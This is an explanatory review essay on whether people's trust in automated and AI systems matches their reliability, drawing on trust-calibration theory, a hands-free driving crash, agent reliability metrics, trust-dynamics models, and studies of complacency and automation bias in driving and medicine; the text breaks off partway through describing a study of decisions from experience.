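# Whether trust in autonomous AI matches its reliability

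## What trust, reliance and reliability mean, and how each is measured

Researchers who study trust in automation examine how people decide what to leave to a machine, and whether those decisions fit what the machine can do. Their work began with autopilots, control rooms and computer decision aids, and now includes AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. This fit matters more as systems gain autonomy, meaning that they do more without a person approving or directing each step. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. However, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no consensus on what "appropriate trust" means, and noted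 that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

A fatal crash in Texas shows how a driver's trust in an automated system can exceed its reliability. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a San Antonio highway hit a Honda stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was running BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) and found that the Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph and that neither the driver nor the car braked. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and otherwise looked mostly at the navigation screen. Ford had designed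 the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, a limitation the owner's manual does not mention.

The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. Its evidence is mostly behavioral, such as the car's camera recordings of where the driver looked. No instrument recorded what the driver expected the car to do.

### Attitude, behavior and performance

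*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is the standard definition in the field. A person relies on a system when they let it act, or follow its advice, without checking. Reliability is how often the system does a given kind of task acceptably under given conditions.

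Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain, taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behavior. An operator (anyone who directs or supervises a system while it works) may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

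A gap between trust and reliance need not be a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 95 of every 100 database changes right, an unnoticed error costs $1,000, and a $20 review catches every error. Skipping the review costs an average of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 per change, so an operator whose trust exactly matches the agent's reliability should still review each change. If an error cost only $100, the average loss would be $5, and the same level of trust would justify skipping the review.

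### Three ways for trust to fit or fail to fit

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability with three measures. We can put numbers on these measures by treating trust as the share of jobs a person expects to go well, though this is a simplification because trust is an attitude.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If a developer expects a coding agent to get 90 of 100 bug fixes right and it gets 70 right, the developer overtrusts it by 20 percentage points. A colleague who expects 50 undertrusts it by the same amount.

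Resolution is how far trust moves when capability moves. Take three versions of the agent and two users:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| User A's trust | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| User B's trust | 60% | 80% | 100% |

User A's trust is right on average and exactly right for version 2, but it changes by only 4 points when the agent's reliability changes by 40. User B overtrusts every version by 10 points, but B's trust rises as much as the agent's reliability with each improvement. B's error is easier to correct because lowering B's trust by 10 points fixes all three judgments.

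Specificity is whether trust distinguishes between parts of a system and between occasions. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of test-writing jobs and 55% of database jobs, and does equal numbers of both. Someone who trusts it at 75% on both has the right average, but undertrusts it by 20 points on tests and overtrusts it by 20 on databases. Lee and See call this a lack of functional specificity. Temporal specificity concerns change over time. If the agent succeeds at 90% of jobs for nine weeks and 60% in the tenth, after a software library changes, its average is 87%, and a user who trusts it at that average overtrusts it by 27 points in the tenth week.

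The San Antonio crash looks like a failure of specificity. Over thousands of miles, a driver may learn that BlueCruise can be good at keeping a car in its lane and following moving traffic, but that experience is not evidence of how it handles a stopped car when travelling at 75 mph.

### Misuse and disuse

Seven years before Lee and See, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways that reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as failures to monitor the automation or as biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that could have helped. According to Lee and See, overtrust leads to misuse and undertrust to disuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Another is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of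 the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, because designers often ignore how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a fault, and a detector catches 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. Among 100,000 cases, it will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Operators who learn to ignore it are responding to a device whose alarms are false about ten times out of eleven.

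Ford faced the same trade-off. It told investigators that its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed because, at long range, the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. This design avoids false alarms, which lead to disuse, but it could endanger a driver who overtrusts the system to brake for a stopped car. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. They hold that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so a finding of misuse does not by itself show that the operator is at fault.

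### Trust that is right by luck

A person's trust in a model can match its reliability for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. The user will often be right, because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If an update cut the model's reliability from 90% to 70% and left the interface unchanged, this user would still trust it as if it were 90% reliable.

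They propose a causal definition, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trustworthiness here means the capacity to keep to some stated "contract", such as making correct predictions or protecting private data. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can measure it, make the model better or worse, and measure it again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Trust that rests only on the interface has no resolution, in the terms of the table above, even if it is well calibrated on a given day. Users need some chance to notice the change in the model, so if their trust stays the same, they may simply have had too little time with the altered version.

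### Why an agent's reliability is not one number

All these comparisons need a measure of reliability, and a success rate alone leaves out a good deal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to distinguish four properties, which it measures with twelve metrics. It calls the success rate "accuracy" and uses "reliability" only for the four properties.

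Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the score is (2*p* − 1)². Two agents can each have 60% accuracy over ten tasks and still differ in consistency. If one always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, *p* is 1 or 0 on every task and it scores 1, the maximum. If the other solves each task in three runs out of five, it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. An operator can learn which tasks to give the first agent but not the second, which is equally likely to fail on any of them. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the sequence of actions and the resources used from run to run.

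Robustness is the share of its performance that an agent keeps when conditions change, such as when an instruction is reworded, a data field is renamed or a tool times out. An agent whose performance falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests has a robustness ratio of 0.75.

Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence helps people foresee its failures. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is well calibrated (calibration here describes the agent's estimates, not a person's trust). But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same on the tasks it fails as on those it completes.

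The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm results. An agent scores 0.99 if it commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks or minor violations, weighted at 0.25, in 4% of tasks, though few operators would regard the two cases as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint because averaging hides rare disasters.

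They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk. Accuracy improved greatly over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Confidence estimates became better calibrated and violations became rarer, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is narrow. They used only two benchmarks, and cut one to 26 tasks because the rest contained errors. They ran each benchmark with a single software setup and used a language model to judge safety. Still, the results show that people can base their trust in an agent on one property, such as its growing accuracy, and misjudge another.

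### What each instrument misses

Questionnaires come closest to measuring trust as an attitude, but only when respondents have something at stake. Jacovi and Miller argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, because they are not vulnerable to its errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies of AI advice, found that when people report less trust, their reliance does not consistently fall to match. It also found that few studies measured behavior after a system's performance had worsened.

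Approval and override rates measure behavior directly, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which outputs were right. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 90 of them sound, and two operators each approve 90. They have the same approval rate even if the first approves only the sound actions and the second approves 81 sound and 9 unsound ones, as would be expected from choosing 90 at random. The rate also does not distinguish a developer who read every line before accepting from one who read nothing, although only the second was relying on the agent.

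Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers distinguish trust from reliance in theory but measure both in much the same way, for instance by how often users agree with the AI. They add that calibration requires a known right answer and a stable standard for judging it. A bug fix that must pass a fixed set of tests nearly meets these conditions, and calibration still applies to well-specified tasks of this kind. For advice on a career or a medical choice, where a person's goals shift as they think, there may be no reliability figure for trust to match.

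Opinion polls cover far more people but collect less information about each. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarizes a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers, in which use of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84% used or planned to use the tools, up from 76% a year earlier, and 33% trusted their accuracy, down from 43%. These figures measure use rather than reliance, and would be the same if developers were checking more of what they generate. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents chose to take part and may not represent developers in general, and that the question about use changed in 2025. A question about AI tools as a class also cannot measure the specificity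 of trust, and there is no single reliability figure to compare the answers with.

### Who sees what evidence

Operators, the public and institutions base their trust on different evidence. Operators see how the system performs on their own tasks, which is the most relevant evidence, but their samples are small. A system that fails on 3% of jobs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 jobs without a failure. Negativity bias (one failure lowers trust by more than one success raises it) or automation complacency (checking less because the system usually works) may also skew operators' judgment.

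Most of the public has no such record. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape trust before any direct contact, and that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Such trust can be warranted if the experts and regulators themselves track reliability.

Companies and regulators can pool test results and incidents from thousands of users to detect failures too rare for one operator to encounter, but they have to learn of the incidents first. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have saved the Ford's forward camera images and sensor readings recorded nothing. Ford learned of the crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum that Ford staff monitor. The NTSB concluded that the federal regulator's data on such crashes are probably incomplete.

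## The view that experience brings trust into line with reliability

On an optimistic view, operators can calibrate their trust in a system just by watching it succeed and fail on their own tasks. Each success raises trust a little and each failure lowers it, so a wrong first impression should fade over many tasks. If that is right, overtrust and undertrust are mostly beginners' problems that more use would correct.

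### Trust follows performance in the laboratory

Lee and Moray published the classic evidence in 1992. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each of 60 trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

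Trust was also related to how operators behaved. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a plant of this kind. A statistical model that combined trust, confidence in one's own manual control and individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. This matters for the optimistic view because trust that tracks reliability is only useful if people check more where their trust is low.

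An experiment with two faults in 60 trials can show that trust reacts to failure, but not whether trust comes to match reliability. To test that, Yang and colleagues varied the reliability of an automated aid. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures, then 40 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one distractor. For each pair, participants chose a picture from memory, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. They knew that the aid was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

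| Aid's reliability | Average trust after 40 trials | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 25.7 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 17.0 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 15.0 |

Trust was 25 points higher where reliability was 20 points higher, which is good resolution in Lee and See's sense. Reading the ratings as percentages is a stretch, since the scale ran from no trust to complete trust, but on that reading the three groups undertrusted the aid by 6 to 13 points. That is fairly close for an experiment that took about half an hour. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues likewise found that people can perceive a system's accuracy and adjust their trust to match. Trust rose when accuracy was above about 70% and fell when it was below.

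Individuals' trust matched reliability less closely than the group averages did. In the 70% group, the standard deviation was 26 points, so many people's trust was far from the aid's actual reliability. Initial differences in trust also partly persisted. Among people using equally reliable aids, those who started 10 points more trusting of automation in general ended about 4.5 points more trusting of their aid.

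Experience can also change how people act when a system fails. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed each fault and, if the student confirmed the diagnosis, carried out the repair. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. At the end of the session, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 accepted this diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Even after their trust had recovered, the students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others.

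### A tally of good and bad experience

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put this kind of learning into a mathematical model. They describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Here α is roughly a tally of good experience and β a tally of bad experience, and the model's prediction of trust is the mean of the distribution:

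trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight, w_f, to β. The weights and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person.

Someone who starts with α = 100 and β = 50 has a trust of 0.67. If w_s = 20 and w_f = 50, a success raises trust to 120/170 = 0.71, and a failure lowers it to 100/200 = 0.50. (Guo and Yang use these weights as an illustration; they are not averages from data.) If the same person has much more experience, with α = 1,000 and β = 500, trust is still 0.67, but a success raises it only to 0.671 and a failure lowers it only to 0.645. Trust stabilizes because each event matters less as the tally grows.

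To find where it settles, let the system's reliability be a constant *r*. After *n* tasks there have been about *rn* successes and (1 − *r*)*n* failures, so α has grown by *rn*·w_s and β by (1 − *r*)*n*·w_f. As *n* increases, these amounts dwarf the starting values. Dropping the starting values and cancelling *n* gives:

settled trust = *r*·w_s / (*r*·w_s + (1 − *r*)·w_f)

The starting values have disappeared, which is the mathematical version of first impressions washing out. However, the weights are still there. If they are equal, the formula reduces to *r* and trust is calibrated. If they are unequal, trust settles somewhere else:

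| Reliability | Settled trust, equal weights | Settled trust, w_s = 20 and w_f = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 14/29 = 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 18/23 = 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 19.8/20.3 = 0.975 |

So trust can stabilize at the wrong level while appearing well informed. A person with the illustrative weights will go on undertrusting a 70% reliable system by 22 percentage points however long they use it. The gap is much smaller at 99% reliability because there are few failures to overweight. Someone with the opposite weights, 50 for a success and 20 for a failure, would overtrust the 70% reliable system, with their trust settling at 85%.

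Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials, steering four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The automated threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang estimated likely parameters from the other 38 people, adjusted them to that person's first ten ratings, and then used one new rating every ten trials. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's earlier statistical model and 0.139 for another model. This accuracy depended partly on the new ratings, and the error rose to 0.085 with one rating every 25 trials. The close fit doesn't show that people's trust matched the automation's reliability, because the model can describe people whose trust settles at the wrong level just as well as people whose trust settles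 at the right one.

Most participants behaved much as the model predicts, and Guo and Yang call them Bayesian decision makers. The rest were oscillators, whose trust kept swinging, or disbelievers, who almost always reported very low trust. Four of the 39 participants were disbelievers, and more use would probably not have brought their trust into line with reliability, at least over 100 trials.

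### Is the reaction to failure a bias?

The memory experiment showed a clear negativity bias. Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the aid was right. When participants chose wrongly both before and after seeing the recommendation, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a correct one raised it by 1.6. When they chose correctly both times, trust fell by 3.7 points or rose by 1.2. The difference in size between the falls and rises was moderate, with Cohen's *d* (the difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.66 and 0.62, respectively.

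People can show "negativity bias" without making a mistake. In Guo and Yang's model, if a person gives successes and failures equal weight and their trust is 0.8, a failure lowers their trust four times as much as a success raises it, because α is four times β. They learn little from a success because they already expected it. Someone who ends up perfectly calibrated to a reliable system will therefore show this bias at every step.

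The same caution applies to how slowly trust recovers. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. An aid that fails once in 21 cases is 95% reliable. Someone who gives successes and failures equal weight, and whose trust started at 0.95, would need 19 successes after a failure to return to that level.

The level trust finally reaches is a better test than the size of each change along the way. If the final ratings in the memory experiment were settled values on a true percentage scale, they would imply that participants gave a failure 1.4 to 2 times the weight of a success. This estimate is rough, because 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle and people may simply avoid the top of a rating scale. It still suggests a real bias, though a milder one than the individual changes imply.

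### Credit and blame

In the model, only the system's own record changes trust, but in the memory experiment other factors changed it too. When the participant's first choice was correct and the aid recommended the wrong picture, trust fell by 3.7 points if the participant kept the correct answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the wrong one (*d* = 0.36). The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues describe this as outcome bias, in which people partly forgive an error that does no harm.

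This could be a problem for anyone who supervises an agent and catches its errors in time. A near miss is as informative about reliability as an accident, but it may lower trust less. The evidence is limited, however, because participants chose whether to switch. Those who switched may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose. There was also no matching effect for correct advice, which did not raise trust significantly more when the final answer was right than when it was wrong.

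Trust also depended on participants' own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right (*d* = 0.53). This is defensible, because a picture the participant got wrong was probably hard, so correct advice on it was better evidence of the aid's skill. But it also means that an expert and a novice could watch the same system produce the same record and trust it to different degrees.

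People can also fail to trust a system more after it succeeds. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. Participants who saw this trusted the adviser less, but they did not trust the AI significantly more than participants who saw it with nothing to correct. Each person saw only one interaction, and the AI was never wrong, so the experiment could have missed a small or gradual gain in trust. Even so, the result counts against the simple version of the view, in which every visible success increases trust in the system.

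### When failures go unseen or reliability changes

Guo and Yang assume that each task plainly succeeds or fails, that the person finds out immediately, and that the system's reliability never changes. They list all three assumptions as limitations. The memory experiment met these conditions almost perfectly, but much of the work people give to AI systems does not. A flaw in a contract or a program may surface months later, some failures are too rare for one user to encounter, and companies replace the models behind their products.

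Missed failures make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system is 70% reliable, and a user notices half of its failures and counts the others as successes. The user sees a success rate of 85%, and with equal weights their trust will settle at 0.85. A user with the illustrative weights of 20 and 50 who misses the same failures will settle at 0.69, close to the true 0.70. This user's trust is accurate only by luck, because missing some failures and overweighting the rest nearly cancel out. If new tests exposed every failure, that user's trust would gradually drop toward 0.48, although the system had not changed.

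A long record also slows adjustment when reliability changes. Suppose a user who weighs every outcome equally has seen a system succeed at 900 of 1,000 tasks, and its reliability then falls to 60%. After 100 more tasks, the tally is 960 out of 1,100, so the user's trust is 87%, which is 27 percentage points too high. Real people may give more weight to recent events than this model does, so experiments are needed to show how quickly they adjust.

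In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials of a task in which people identified the dominant color. Trust appropriately fell when reliability declined from 100% to 50%, but it also fell when reliability improved from 50% to 100%. It rose when reliability improved from 70% to 100%. They conclude that people have difficulty regaining trust after using an unreliable system, and advise against introducing people to automation before it is reliable enough.

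The tally model is one possible explanation. If reliability rises steadily from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, the user sees about 225 successes and 75 failures. With a weight of 20 for each success and 50 for each failure, and ignoring the starting values, trust would end at about 0.55. A user who began with moderately high trust would therefore trust the aid less at the end, when it had stopped making mistakes, than at the start.

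Declines in reliability are more dangerous than improvements, and people need a lot of evidence to detect small declines. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned how well the aid normally performed, usually over 60 trials. They then completed 100 more trials, verifying the aid's outputs, and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. Its reliability had dropped by 10 percentage points, by 5 or not at all.

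Tan and colleagues estimated that an aid's reliability would have to drop by 16 to 18 percentage points for half of the participants to report a decline within 20 trials. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest drop in the experiment was smaller. Part of the difficulty is that 20 trials provide little evidence of a decline. An aid that falls from 90% to 80% will make about four errors in 20 trials, but an aid still at 90% has a 13% chance of making at least that many. Within 100 trials, the necessary drop was only 2.5 points for an aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for one that started at 90%.

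These last two figures overstate how well people noticed declines, because many participants reported declines that had not happened. For the aid that started at 75%, the fitted curves imply that a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline by trial 100 when nothing had changed, and a 68% chance after a 5-point drop. For the aid that started at 90%, the chances were 9% and 55%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first errors as chance, which would explain why participants reported fewer declines for that aid. But participants were also better at telling real declines from imaginary ones when the aid had started at 90%. A 5-point drop increases that aid's errors by half, from 10 to 15 per 100, but the other aid's by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

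Those participants were looking for a decline and could verify every output. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, studied something closer to ordinary use. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden observer introduced flaws into some of its answers. The interface displayed a trustworthiness score for the chatbot, which the flaws lowered. Even so, after 16 of the 25 interventions, the researchers' running estimate of the person's trust did not change, and experts were no more responsive than novices.

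The study was small and had no control group. It also estimated trust mainly from whether people accepted the answers, so it can't distinguish people who missed a flaw from those who noticed it and thought it unimportant. Still, the contrast with the memory experiment suggests that feedback may matter. Participants in that experiment learned after every trial whether their answer was correct, while the chatbot's users had to judge a legal or financial analysis for themselves.

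## The view that people come to trust automation too much

On a more pessimistic view, experience with a system that works well makes people worse at supervising it. The more reliable the system is, the less they check it, so they are less likely to catch a failure when one occurs. They also get less practice at the work they must take over when it fails.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this view, and is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that automation makes the operator worse at both.

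Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when something unusual goes wrong. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to a sudden fault doesn't have that time. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants then depended on being monitored by people who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

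Monitoring automation is also difficult. According to laboratory research on vigilance that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

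Much of this argument does not depend on trust. An operator who knew exactly how often a controller failed would still lose unused skills and struggle to stay alert, so calibrated trust alone would not make someone a good supervisor.

### Complacency and automation bias

Later researchers studied how trust and attention affect how people check automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Automation complacency arises when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, such as when a pharmacist misses a dangerous drug combination because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, such as when a pharmacist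 cancels a safe prescription because of a false alert.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both problems in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This directly challenges the optimistic view, but it may not apply to every kind of experience, since seeing an aid fail may work where a warning does not. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail early were less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis later.

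*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants using the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using the alternating one.

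This comparison shows an effect of steady reliability more than of high reliability, because some of the participants with constant reliability had a routine that was constantly poor. Even so, it is often taken to show that high reliability breeds complacency. The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and participants then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The researchers assigned the competing tasks in the experiment, but people on the road may find their own, like the safety driver who was looking at a phone before the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

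### Drivers over four weeks

A half-hour session cannot show how people behave once a system is familiar. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 drivers for a month and recorded them on video. Half the drivers had a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and the other half had a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system also kept the car centered in its lane. Drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once they were used to the lane centering, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

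This is what the pessimistic view predicts, and it happened in ordinary driving, without anyone telling the drivers to do a second task. However, only ten people drove the Volvo, and they chose when to switch the system on, perhaps favoring easy stretches of road. The trial measured disengagement, not missed hazards. Some of the change could even reflect well-calibrated trust, if drivers took their hands off the wheel but kept watching for hazards the car could not handle.

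### Experts who follow wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice about cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

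Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Since only half of the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those three cases was probably closer to 28 points.

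Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so the gaps combine the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. A comparison with unaided doctors isolates the harm, which is smaller than the combined gap. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions based on real cases. Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers focused on a set of AI predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. For the conditions these predictions concerned, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions.

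Another experiment found that experts rarely abandoned a correct judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or 7% of the 560. The rate would be higher if it counted only assessments in which the AI was wrong. Making their own estimates first may also have helped these experts resist wrong advice, but their task differs too much from the radiologists' for a clean comparison.

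It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people's decisions significantly worse under either label. Doctors may find it hard to ignore a plausible second opinion, whatever its source.

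An expert may be right to consider an AI's advice even if it sometimes misleads them. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, and right advice raises it by 5. If a share *q* of the advice is wrong, the average effect is 5(1 − *q*) − 12*q* points, which is positive as long as *q* is below 5/17, or about 29%. Following some wrong advice therefore doesn't prove overtrust. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had little reason to expect that 30% of the rest would be wrong.

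### Why a clean record misleads

The radiologists' problem arises whenever failures are rare, even for people who pay full attention and reason well. Suppose a system succeeds with probability *r* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *rⁿ*. If *r* is 0.999, the chance of 500 successes in a row is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. So after 500 uses each, about 61% of users will never have seen the system fail, about 30% will have seen one failure, and about 9% will have seen two or more.

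If each user divides the failures they have seen by the number of uses, their estimates will average the true rate of one failure in 1,000. But 61% of users will estimate that the system never fails, and the 30% who saw one failure will estimate a rate of 1 in 500, twice the true rate. Negativity bias won't correct the majority's estimates, because these users have seen no failure to overweight.

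A clean record also does little to distinguish a very good system from a slightly worse one:

| True reliability | Users with no failures after 500 uses |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 8% |
| 99.0% | 0.7% |

Someone who has used a system 500 times without a failure can be fairly sure that it is more than 99% reliable. But they can't tell whether it is 99.9% or 99.8% reliable, although it would fail twice as often at 99.8%. If it is 99.9% reliable, they would have to use it about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

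Psychologists have found that people act as though they give too little weight to rare events they learn about from experience. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice*, gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others learned about the gambles by pressing buttons on a screen to sample each one as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

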